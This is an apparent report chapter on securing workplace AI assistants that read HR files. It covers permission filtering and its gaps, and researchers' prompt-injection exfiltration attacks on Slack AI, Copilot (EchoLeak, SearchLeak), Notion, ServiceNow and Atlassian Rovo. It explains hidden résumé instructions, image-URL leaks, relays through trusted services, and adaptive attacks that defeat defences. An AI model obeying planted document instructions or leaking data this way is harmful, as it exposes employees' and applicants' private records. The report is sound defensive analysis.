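A copied access list can go out of date. Suppose Ben moves from HR to sales. Azure looks up his groups when he searches, so his access through the HR group should end soon after someone removes him from that group. But if the sheet's list also names Ben personally, deleting his name in SharePoint doesn't affect his searches until the index receives the change.

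Older preview versions of Azure AI Search recorded a file's SharePoint permissions only when they first indexed it, and Microsoft told customers to reindex after later changes. The May 2026 version can update permissions incrementally, though still with a delay. Microsoft (2026) lists stale permissions as a trade-off in a design its engineers published in April 2026. For its managed knowledge bases, Amazon Web Services uses a two-stage check that it says stays current even when SharePoint permissions change between updates.

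Caches cause similar delays. Microsoft says a user's first filtered searches are slower partly because of caching, which suggests that later searches reuse some stored permission data. A cache of finished answers would be riskier. If an assistant stored the answer it gave Ben about pay bands and reused it when Ana asked the same question, she would get the figures without any search. The developer would have to record who may see each stored answer. In ConfusedPilot, deleted text rather than an old permission stayed available for a short time.

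Permissions may also not be fully enforced when a file's access list is very long. Azure supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file, and Microsoft says it may not enforce entries beyond that limit.

A more ordinary problem is that the original permissions are too generous. Perhaps someone in HR shared the pay-band sheet with the whole company to save time. Ana could always have opened it, but she didn't know it existed. When she asks about salaries, the assistant finds the sheet, and the filter lets it through because she has permission to read it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a Slashdot item from November 2024 whose headline reported that Copilot customers had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. The headline is about access to files and isn't evidence of prompt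 injection.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* blames the customers' data management. That is mostly fair, although badly shared files had some accidental protection before these assistants arrived because they were hard to find. Microsoft advises administrators to look for overshared sites, make sure every site has an owner and clean up unused ones. An employer could sensibly start by checking who can open its pay, medical and disciplinary files.

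### When more than one person sees the answer

An ordinary permission filter checks only what the person asking is allowed to read. Suppose Ana and Ben share a group chat with the assistant, and Ben asks about pay bands. Ben is allowed to read the pay sheet, so the filter lets the assistant use it, and Ana sees the answer even if she isn't allowed to read the sheet.

Bhatt and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, propose a stricter rule. Content may enter the model's prompt only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. If R(p) is the set of files that person p may read, the files available to a conversation between p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are

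R(p₁) ∩ R(p₂) ∩ … ∩ R(pₙ)

For the group chat:

- R(Ana) = {handbook page, staff note}
- R(Ben) = {handbook page, staff note, pay-band sheet, Carl's résumé}
- R(Ana) ∩ R(Ben) = {handbook page, staff note}

The assistant can't use the sheet or the résumé in the shared chat, although Ben can still ask about them on his own.

The rule also covers people who receive what the assistant writes. In the main attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides instructions in the email for her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches the figure. The revenue is $7 million, so the draft reply suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, and Bob learns the revenue. In another version, Bob hides the instructions in a document that he and Alice are writing together. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the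 document, it draws on her private files, and Bob reads the result.

An applicant could try the same attack with an interview date and a salary limit, though the paper reports no such case. It presents its attacks as worked examples and gives no success rates.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the common defences make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. A filter on incoming text can miss a hidden command, and a filter on outgoing text would miss a revenue figure encoded as a meeting date. They say the attack would work even against CaMeL, which fixes the assistant's steps before the assistant reads untrusted content. Small failure rates matter because an attacker can try again. If a detector missed 2% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting at least one past it.

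Under the proposed rule, the revenue file never reaches the model, because Bob isn't allowed to read it. The system doesn't have to recognise Bob's text as hostile, which helps because his request could look just like one from Alice's manager. As an exception, if Alice reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant may ask for her consent to use the file. She then decides whether to share the revenue with Bob, which is much easier than judging whether a date contains a code. But a busy person who gets many such requests may start approving them out of habit.

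The rule is strict about outsiders. When Ben writes to Carl, the intersection is empty because Carl isn't on the access list of any company file, including the company's copy of his own résumé. The assistant would need Ben's consent even to quote the company's rules on interview expenses. Employers might reasonably mark some files as safe to send to applicants to make the rule bearable.

Bhatt and colleagues call the result provable confidentiality, but the proof assumes that the access lists are correct and current. They leave changing and mistaken lists to future work. If HR has accidentally shared the pay-band sheet with everyone, it is in every employee's readable set and therefore in the intersection of those sets.

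### The rule applied to training

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on the company's own documents. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, then hold what it learned, and a retrieval filter can't remove it. In an HR example from Bhatt and colleagues, a model trained on compensation policies may reveal them, perhaps in paraphrase, to an employee outside HR. An ordinary question might be enough to cause this, without any attack.

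They find the usual remedies too weak here. Software that scans answers for sensitive patterns, such as identity numbers, can't tell whether an answer came from training documents that the person asking isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness during training, normally limits what a model reveals about any single record. But a pay policy may be spread over hundreds of related documents, and protecting them all together would take so much randomness that the model would be of little use.

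One proposal would let a person use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. The administrator can name a group and train on the files that all its members can open. Otherwise, software looks for a set of people and a set of documents such that every person may read every document, aiming for the largest possible number of people times number of documents. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, so the software tries each distinct access list as a candidate.

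Suppose the company has 100 employees, five of whom work in HR. A model for all staff could use two files, the handbook page and the staff note, so its score would be 100 employees × 2 files = 200. A model for HR could use all four files, so its score would be 5 employees × 4 files = 20. The software would choose the model for all staff and leave out the pay-band sheet.

Microsoft has implemented this half of the proposal in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies tune a model on their own data. The administrator chooses which security groups will use the model, and Microsoft says the software automatically leaves out files that those groups can't access. In mid-2026, the product overview still described it as an early-access preview. The paper doesn't claim that any product enforces the intersection rule during retrieval.

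Training also makes old permissions harder to correct. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reposts a Microsoft notice, tuning uses a snapshot of the source files that doesn't update when they change, so the company may have to retrain the model. The data-loss-prevention policies on the original SharePoint files don't apply to the snapshot.

### The right to read and the right to write

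Vendors argue that permissions limit the damage an assistant can do. Microsoft says Copilot for Microsoft 365 shows people only organisational data they have permission to view. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft repeated this in guidance it updated in August 2026. Even if planted text completely controlled what Ana's assistant searched for, the assistant couldn't retrieve the pay-band sheet, provided that the permissions were correct and the search used her identity.

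Ben has no such protection if text in Carl's résumé directs Ben's assistant to the sheet, because Ben is allowed to read both files. The hiring-tracker leak in Notion, which the next section describes, is of this kind. The attack can expose only what Ben can read, but for an HR officer that may include salaries, medical notes and disciplinary records.

The intersection rule doesn't clearly help either. Ben is alone in the chat when he asks for a summary of the résumé, so the assistant can use everything he may read. An outside recipient appears only if the planted text gets the assistant to send a message, and by then the salaries are already in the prompt, so the system would have to check again before sending. It could instead count Carl as a participant because he wrote the résumé, but then the assistant couldn't compare his experience with an internal job description unless Ben consented.

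Reading permissions also leave out the question of who can put text in front of the assistant. If W(d) is the set of people who can write to file d, the people whose text can reach the assistant of user u are

reach(u) = the union of W(d) for every file d in R(u)

Every employee can get text to Ana's assistant because she may read the staff note. They can all get text to Ben's assistant too, and so can Carl. If 300 people apply for a job, all of those strangers can get text to Ben's assistant. Each file that Ben gains the right to read may put more information at risk and let more people try to obtain it.

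| Situation | Does a correct read filter stop it? |
|---|---|
| Ana asks about salaries | Yes, because she may not read the pay-band sheet |
| A colleague puts a false leave figure in the staff note, and Ana asks about leave | No, because she may read the note |
| Carl's résumé directs Ben's assistant to the pay-band sheet | No, because Ben may read both files |

Both attacks on Copilot in the previous section depended on the attacker being able to write text that Copilot would read. For the company's own files, ConfusedPilot suggested limiting who can edit them, which here would mean removing the staff note from the knowledge base or letting only HR edit it. An employer can't stop applicants from writing their own résumés, so it needs to control what the assistant does after reading them, for example with integrity labels.

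### OWASP's résumé scenario

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers both access control and hidden instructions in one entry. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) recommends fine-grained access controls and "permission-aware" vector stores. It also describes an attack in which an applicant hides a command in a résumé, using white text on a white background. A RAG system for initial screening takes in the file, and the model later recommends the unqualified applicant when someone asks about their qualifications.

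The scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. A search about one applicant may have only a few chunks to choose from, so it is more likely to return the command than a search of a large general collection would be. Current models may or may not obey the command once it is retrieved.

OWASP classifies the résumé attack as data poisoning. It recommends permission-aware storage only for a different scenario, where one group's search retrieves another group's data. This is the right division, because recruiters must be able to read the résumés they screen, so permission filtering wouldn't keep out a malicious one.

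Its advice on the résumé is less clear. It recommends text extraction tools that "ignore formatting and detect hidden content". Ignoring formatting lets white text through, so only the detection is useful, and even that would miss a false claim written in visible text.

OWASP also tells companies to validate every document before it enters the knowledge base and to accept data only from trusted, verified sources. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the 2026 edition of the list kept all ten risk categories, so this risk is still on it. HR can follow the advice about sources for a benefits guide by checking that the file came from the insurer. But verifying that a résumé came from Carl doesn't make its contents safer, because Carl himself has a reason to hide instructions in it.

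## 2024 to 2026: files that make the assistant leak company records

A permission filter doesn't stop text in Carl's résumé from directing Ben's assistant to the pay-band sheet, but Carl gains nothing unless the salaries end up somewhere he can read them. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found ways to extract records through general workplace assistants made by Slack, Microsoft, Notion, ServiceNow and Atlassian. One demonstration used a résumé and a hiring tracker, but none of the researchers reported a theft from a real employer.

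### Three conditions for a leak

Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* sets out the three conditions behind these attacks, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant can reach private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send that data out.

| Ben's task | Private records in reach | Untrusted text | Way out | Can Carl get the salaries? |
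|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about pay bands, using only HR's own files | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Summarise Carl's résumé, with no other file in reach | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare Carl's expected salary with the pay bands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model obeys the planted text |
| The same comparison, with every way out closed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The conditions can come from separate requests. If Ben asks about the pay-band sheet early in a chat and uploads the résumé an hour later, the model's prompt may well contain both.

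Removing any one condition prevents the theft. A hiring team can't do without the résumés, and it often needs the private records to judge applicants against. The remaining condition is a way to send data out, and many of the vendors' fixes have concentrated on blocking it. Blocking it doesn't prevent the other two harms, because planted text can raise Carl's score or change a leave figure without sending any data out.

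### How a web address carries data

Assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and images. The notation for an image includes a web address. To load the image, Ben's browser sends a request containing the rest of the address to the server named in it.

Whoever writes an image address chooses what follows the server's name. Suppose planted text gets the model to write an image address that names Carl's server and continues with "band3-max-82000". Ben's browser sends those characters to Carl's server as soon as it displays the answer. Web servers normally log requests, so Carl can read the salary ceiling in his log even if his server doesn't return a picture. Many servers accept addresses of several thousand characters, which is enough for a short list of candidates and what they hope to earn.

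A link can carry data in the same way, but the browser sends nothing until someone clicks it. Some assistants also have a tool that opens web pages. Its requests usually come from the vendor's server, and Ben may see no sign of them on his screen.

### Slack AI and the click

In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor described an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's chat messages. The attacker had an account in the company's Slack workspace and posted the planted text in a public channel that nobody else had joined. The victim had stored an access key in a private channel. When he asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both his message and the attacker's, because every member can read public channels. The answer included a link to log in again, with the key in the link's address.

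Slack AI read only messages when PromptArmor tested it. On 14 August, Slack extended it to files in channels and direct messages. PromptArmor hadn't tested files but thought a PDF with hidden text would probably work too. The attacker would then not need an account, as long as an employee uploaded the PDF.

Slack first replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It later said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The case was a demonstration by researchers.

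### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An outsider could use EchoLeak without the user clicking anything. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

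The attack started with an ordinary email. The recipient didn't have to open it, because Copilot searched the mailbox whenever it answered a question. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's protections in turn.

The email first had to pass a classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming text. The attacker wrote her instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning an AI, and the classifier let them through.

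Copilot's search then had to return the email. Aim Labs suggested sending one long message with many sections, each repeating the planted text under a different topic. The software cuts such a message into chunks, so each section can match a different question. The sample topics included employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, so a question like Ana's about parental leave could have triggered the attack.

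When Copilot retrieved a section, the planted text instructed it to find the most sensitive information in its prompt and put it in a web address. That information could come from the user's files and emails. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation gets the model to use data that only insiders should see.

The attack still had to get past two defenses on Copilot's output. The first removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common Markdown notation in which the address is written separately from the link's text. The same notation worked for images, which a browser loads without a click. The second defense was a content security policy, a list of approved servers that a website sends to the browser with each page. The browser refuses to load images from any server that isn't on the list. Microsoft's list didn't include the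 attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the browser reached the attacker's server through Teams.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on an AI assistant. "Zero-click" is slightly generous, since the user still has to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, although many ordinary questions would do. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considered it an extended version of attacks already known from a dozen products. It stood out because it defeated so many protections in a widely used product that Microsoft was actively defending.

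Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*.

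### Notion 3.0 and its search tool

Companies use Notion to keep notes, documents and small databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, included AI agents that can carry out tasks in several steps. Within a day of the release, Abi Raghuram published an attack on these agents, which Willison describes in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*.

A user asks the agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions tell the agent to take clients' names and annual revenue from a list, join them into one string, and add that string to an address on the attacker's server. The agent passes the address to its web-search tool, which accepts web addresses as well as search terms, so the attacker's server receives the client list.

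As a short-term fix, Willison suggested that Notion stop the search tool from accepting web addresses. He warned that Notion's connections to services such as Gmail, GitHub and Jira might also leak data, and that Notion let users decide whether to enable them, though users were unlikely to understand the danger. Neither he nor Schneier reports a reply from Notion or a real theft.

### The résumé and the hiring tracker

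Less than four months later, PromptArmor got data out of Notion without using the search tool. PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published on 7 January 2026, describes the closest documented case to the example of Ben and Carl. The product is still a general workspace assistant, but the file is a résumé and the data belongs to a hiring team.

A recruiter uploads a normal-looking PDF résumé to Notion's AI chat and asks for help updating the notes on the candidate in a hiring tracker, which is open beside the chat. The white space between the candidate's job title and contact details contains instructions in white, one-point type, with a white image on top to hide them further.

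The planted text directs the assistant to collect all the text in the tracker, append it to an address on the attacker's server, and insert an image with that address into the tracker page. Notion then shows the recruiter a warning and asks whether to trust the outside site. By then, Notion has saved the edit and the browser has requested the image, so the data leaves whether the recruiter accepts or refuses.

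The attacker's log contained salary expectations, feedback on candidates, internal details about the role, and the company's diversity hiring goals. An applicant with that log would know what rivals hoped to earn and what the interviewers thought of them, even if those rivals had never used the assistant.

The warning was sensible, but Notion saved the image before the recruiter answered, so a refusal could not keep the tracker private. Even if Notion had waited, the recruiter would have needed to notice that a long web address contained the tracker's text, which someone with 300 applications to process could easily miss.

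Notion also uses a language model to scan uploaded files and warn about malicious ones. PromptArmor argued that planted text could make the scanner classify a file as safe, or could arrive through a source that Notion didn't appear to scan, such as a web page, but bypassing the scanner wasn't its focus. The argument is plausible, but PromptArmor gives no success rate. Its demonstration is therefore good evidence of how records can leak, but only weak evidence of how often a malicious résumé would get past the scanner and leak them.

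PromptArmor reported the flaw to Notion on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts vulnerability reports for its clients. Five days later the report was closed as "not applicable". PromptArmor then published its findings, and the Notion team got in touch the same day, saying that HackerOne had dealt with the report before it reached them. On 8 January 2026 Notion confirmed that a fix had been live since the previous night.

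That fix covers edits to documents. PromptArmor had also found that the drafting assistant in Notion Mail loaded outside images in email drafts, which could leak the contents of other pages mentioned in the user's request. PromptArmor's update of 8 January doesn't mention this problem. The company reported no theft by either method.

### Leaks that stay inside the company's system

An attacker who already has an account may not need an outside server. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described an attack on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software, which many companies use for IT and HR requests. The attacker, an employee with few permissions, planted instructions in a field of a support ticket. When a colleague with broader permissions asked an agent to deal with the ticket, the instructions made that agent call another that could read and change other records.

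The agents worked with the permissions of the colleague who had started the task, so they could copy a record the attacker wasn't allowed to open into one she could open. This is a clear case of a confused deputy. Default settings helped the attack by placing agents in a common team where each could find the others. AppOmni said the attack worked even with ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection turned on.

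ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. AppOmni advised customers to require human supervision for powerful agents and divide agents into separate teams. This was again a researcher's demonstration, and it used text in a ticket instead of an attached file. AppOmni reported no theft of HR records.

An earlier attack on an Atlassian product extracted data in much the same way. An agent could read private data and post replies to public issues, so an attacker who planted text in a public issue could collect the data from the reply. Willison recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker might be able to read. Blocking images or outside servers wouldn't stop this attack, because the data leaves through the product's ordinary reply feature.

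### Atlassian Rovo: two attacks and one confirmed fix

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, where companies keep internal pages. It can also search connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. In August 2026 two security firms each published an attack on it, one using a file and the other a link.

#### The uploaded file

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide containing hidden text and asks Rovo to organise his Jira tickets. Rovo reasonably starts by searching Jira and Confluence. The hidden text then causes it to add what it found to an attacker's web address and open that address with its page-retrieval tool. If the user returns to the chat later, he sees suggestions for his tickets and no trace of the transfer.

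The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left the tool that opens web pages. PromptArmor says the attack worked because nothing prevented the tool from opening an address that Rovo had put together itself.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It followed up in June and July but heard nothing more. When it published its findings on 5 August, it said Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the finding about the web-search setting comes from PromptArmor alone. It also objects to PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the victim has to upload the file and make a request.

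#### The crafted link

The other attack, described in *RovoBlast* (2026) by the security firm Varonis, used a link instead of a file. A link to Rovo could include text for the chat box, and Rovo ran that text when a signed-in user clicked the link. One of Rovo's tools, a research agent that could browse any website, then sent company data out. Varonis demonstrated this with Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the person who reported it checked the fix.

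#### Atlassian's reply and the present status

The July fix came almost a month before PromptArmor described Rovo as still vulnerable, so it apparently didn't stop the file attack, though neither firm says whether it had any effect on it. By early October 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a fix for the file attack. Neither firm reported that anyone had used its technique against a real organisation.

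Atlassian responded to the findings about the link in a statement published in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. The company said it was working with customers on protective controls, that prompt injection affects AI systems across the industry, and that a user must first give Rovo untrusted content. It advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. This is reasonable advice for a guide downloaded from the web but, like OWASP's advice about verified sources, it helps little with résumés.

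Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes two switches, one for searching the web and one for opening public web pages, both on by default. Turning off the second might well block the file attack, but an employer would have to test this. The instructions don't state whether the switch applies to addresses that Rovo composes, and they warn that a connected tool may still work when web access is off.

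Administrators can also block Rovo for particular applications. However, The Hacker News reports that if a company has several Jira products on one site, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as any of them still has Rovo enabled.

### Closing the ways out

Each fix applies to a particular kind of request, and the computer that sends the request largely determines which fix can work.

| Way out | What sends the request | Where researchers found it | Fix |
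|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer or page | The user's browser, automatically | EchoLeak, Notion AI | Block outside images, or limit them with a content security policy |
| Link in an answer | The user's browser, after a click | Slack AI | Remove links to outside sites |
| Tool that searches or opens pages | Usually the vendor's server | Notion 3.0, Rovo | Refuse addresses that the model composed, or allow only approved sites |
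| Link preview in a messaging app | The messaging company's server | PromptArmor's research on messaging apps | Turn off previews for AI-written messages |
| Text added to a record the attacker can read | No outside request | ServiceNow | Ask a person before the assistant writes |

Blocking outside images is the simplest of these. The chat window can show a placeholder and load the picture only if the user agrees. Few people need pictures from unknown websites in an answer about leave, so blocking them would make an HR assistant only slightly less useful.

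A content security policy also covers images missed by the software that cleans up the model's answer, because the browser applies the policy itself. But it generally doesn't stop a user from following a link, and it has no effect on a page-opening tool that runs on the vendor's server. Even a perfect image policy would not have stopped Notion's search tool from leaking the client list.

The browser can't block link previews either. When an assistant posts a link in a messaging app, the app may open the address immediately to show a title and picture. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports PromptArmor's view that the messaging platforms are mainly responsible for preventing these leaks, by letting developers turn off previews for AI-generated text. An employer that puts its HR assistant in a team chat therefore relies on both the assistant's vendor and the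 messaging platform.

A domain allowlist, which names the sites that a browser or tool may contact, doesn't prevent leaks if an attacker can use a listed site to receive or forward data. EchoLeak used an approved Teams service to relay the request. PromptArmor advised Notion to make sure that nobody could use its image servers to forward requests elsewhere. An approved file-sharing site would also be a weak point if the attacker could open an account there and read the data sent to it.

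Vendors can also let a tool open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, not ones the model wrote. This would have blocked the Rovo attack as PromptArmor described it, but it may not stop an attacker who extracts data one piece at a time. As a hypothetical example, suppose Carl's website lists ten addresses, one for each digit, and the assistant may open any of them because a search found the page. Planted text could direct it to spell out a five-digit salary by making five visits in a particular order. Checking each address separately can miss this because the order of the visits carries the information.

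Microsoft's experience is the clearest evidence that blocking one route for leaking data leaves others open. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes three linked flaws. A link on a Microsoft address could carry a prompt injection, a timing error undermined the software that removes unsafe code from answers, and a flaw in Bing made Microsoft's server send a request on the attacker's behalf. The attacker could reach emails, calendar entries and files. As Varonis notes, the assistant had no direct access to the internet, but the data could still leave through a trusted service, which was Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak.

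After these fixes, the model can still take instructions from a document. Schneier wrote in September 2025 that no AI agent was secure against these attacks. Blocking a route for data to leave is still worthwhile, because it prevents a known method of theft whether or not anyone recognises the planted text. But each connector, preview or new kind of output the vendor adds gives data another route out, so an employer has to repeat its tests after such changes.

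Varonis advises companies to disconnect unused integrations, disable browsing tools they don't need, and keep HR, legal and finance records out of Rovo's reach. An HR department that wants an assistant can't follow the last recommendation exactly. It could use one assistant that summarises résumés and has no access to other files, and another that answers questions about pay from HR's documents. Ben would have to copy a candidate's expected salary from one to the other by hand, which would take a few seconds.

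## 2024 to 2026: filters, trained resistance and the attacks that adapted

Blocking the ways an assistant can send data out doesn't prevent wrong answers or swayed judgments. Those harms can be prevented only if the model reads planted text without acting on it or never receives it. Developers therefore mark a file's text as data, train the model to rank instructions by their source, or scan files with a detector. These methods often worked against attacks their designers already knew about. But in 2025, researchers designed new attacks against specific defences, and most of those defences failed.

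### Marking a file's text as data

Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting in 2024. The assistant's software marks every passage that comes from a document, and the system prompt instructs the model to take facts from marked text but not orders. The simplest mark is a pair of delimiters around the passage. A more thorough version changes the passage itself, for instance by putting an unusual character in place of every space. A sentence from the handbook would then reach the model like this:

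Eligible^employees^may^take^16^weeks^of^paid^leave

An attacker can try to escape delimiters by putting a fake closing delimiter in the middle of a file. Marks between all the words are harder to escape, because the software adds them to everything in the file, including fake delimiters. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so that the request comes last in the prompt.

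Both methods need few resources and no access to the model's weights. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a detector called Prompt Shields. But the model can still follow instructions in marked text, and how often it does varies a lot. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested delimiter-based spotlighting on the open model Llama 3.1 70B with five types of known attack. The attacks' average success rate was 70.5% without a defence and 56.6% with spotlighting. Spotlighting made almost no difference against one type, which imitates the boundaries between turns in a conversation (96.7% without it and 96.5% with it).

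### Training a model to rank instructions

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks the sources of text that a model receives. The system prompt comes first, then the user's message, then anything from documents or tools. The model's developer trains it on examples in which these sources conflict and the correct answer follows the higher-ranked one. An employer can't add this training to a finished product, so it depends on what the model's developer has done.

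Structured queries are closer to the separate inputs that Willison wanted in 2022. In StruQ (2024), the application puts the request and the document into two slots separated by special tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the document. StruQ also trains the model on examples where the document slot contains a command and the correct answer ignores it. Meta SecAlign (2025) trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores the planted command over one that obeys it.

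StruQ combines its two slots into one sequence of tokens and relies on the model's training to treat them differently, whereas a parameterised query keeps its parts separate.

### Scanning files and chunks

A detector can scan a whole file when Ben uploads it, or each chunk before it enters the prompt. Many detectors are small models trained on harmless text and known attacks. An employer can add one without changing the assistant's main model.

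Wording that looks harmless can get past a detector. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier because it was worded as if for a human reader, and one of the two detectors in Zhu's tests flagged only 2% of forged labels. Detectors also flag harmless text, and an HR handbook is likely to cause many false alarms because it consists largely of instructions. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M on synthetic examples. The detector caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless passages, many of them ordinary how-to text.

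Blocking a list of known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword a command to avoid them. Detectors have also had mixed results on real résumés.

### What happened when attackers adapted

In the most important test of these methods, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Ten were mainly for prompt injection, and two were for jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

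Their attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker writes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to choose better tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, with a reward for each success.
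- A search program has a language model rewrite the most promising texts, and keeps the best rewrites.
- People write the attacks. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to work. The table shows the results for nine of the ten prompt-injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
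|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on structured queries | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer safe answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request, and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

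Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks from a public benchmark, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed. The attacker could switch the model to a different task, which the model then performed with over 80% accuracy.

The attacks that worked were fairly ordinary. One beat sandwiching by presenting the harmful step as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help. Attacks on StruQ imitated a system prompt. One that got past Protect AI's detector read like a routine note about a new company policy on record-keeping, which is a particular problem for HR because its files contain many genuine notes about new policies.

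On a subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power, and in the tests on detectors the attacking program saw the detector's confidence score after every attempt. They tested whether a defence could be broken and didn't measure how much effort that takes. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

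Carl has a harder job than these attackers, because he sends one résumé and never sees the assistant's output. But if he can get an account with the same product, he can test versions of his résumé before sending one. A colleague who wants to change Ana's leave figure has an easier job than Carl, because she can edit the staff note, ask the company's own assistant about parental leave, and edit again until the answer changes. Both cases are inferences from the study's method, since the study included no HR system.

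### Why a fixed test overstates protection

Suppose a test contains ten known attacks. Nine never work against a defence and one works every time. With p(a) as the success rate of attack a, the test reports the average:

(p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(a₁₀)) / 10 = 10%

An attacker who can try all ten will use the one that works, so her success rate is the highest of the ten, 100%. If the designers then train their model or detector on all ten, the measured rate may fall to 0%, but an eleventh attack could still work.

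Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. To test a defence convincingly, its designer has to attack it using knowledge of how it works. Even if that attack fails, the defence isn't proven secure, because someone else might find a better attack.

### Defences for document search in 2026

Three papers from 2026 propose defences for RAG systems. Two report no results against an attacker who knows the defence, and the third reports a test of one such attack.

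#### Layers around a chatbot

Ahmed and colleagues combine marking and detection in three layers. The first scans what the user types. The second scans retrieved chunks for known attack phrases, tags each part of the prompt by its source, and tells the model that lower-ranked text can't override higher-ranked text. The third checks the finished answer for signs of a successful attack, such as passages copied from the system prompt.

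The tests of the layered defense used GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a knowledge base of 500 product documents. Across 284 test attacks, the combined layers cut the average success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer cut it to 38.6%. This is decent evidence that combining layers helps against known attacks. Of the 32 attacks that got through, 12 used new phrasing and eight put a hint in a document instead of an outright command.

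Several details make the 11.3% less reassuring. Only 100 of the 284 attacks were in the indirect categories, and the rest came from the user. The team also paraphrased each original attack twice. If the random split put one version in the training data and another in the test, the classifier was tested on an attack very similar to one it was trained on. The paper also gives two different totals for its own attacks, 2,240 in the description of the sources and 2,840 in the final table.

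The false alarm rates are also hard to explain. The first layer alone blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless questions, but all three layers together did so for only 4.8%. A question that the first layer blocks stays blocked, so the combined rate should be at least 5.1% unless the team changed the thresholds. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the second layer removes attacks before they reach the third, but that wouldn't lower the rate for harmless questions, which contain no attacks.

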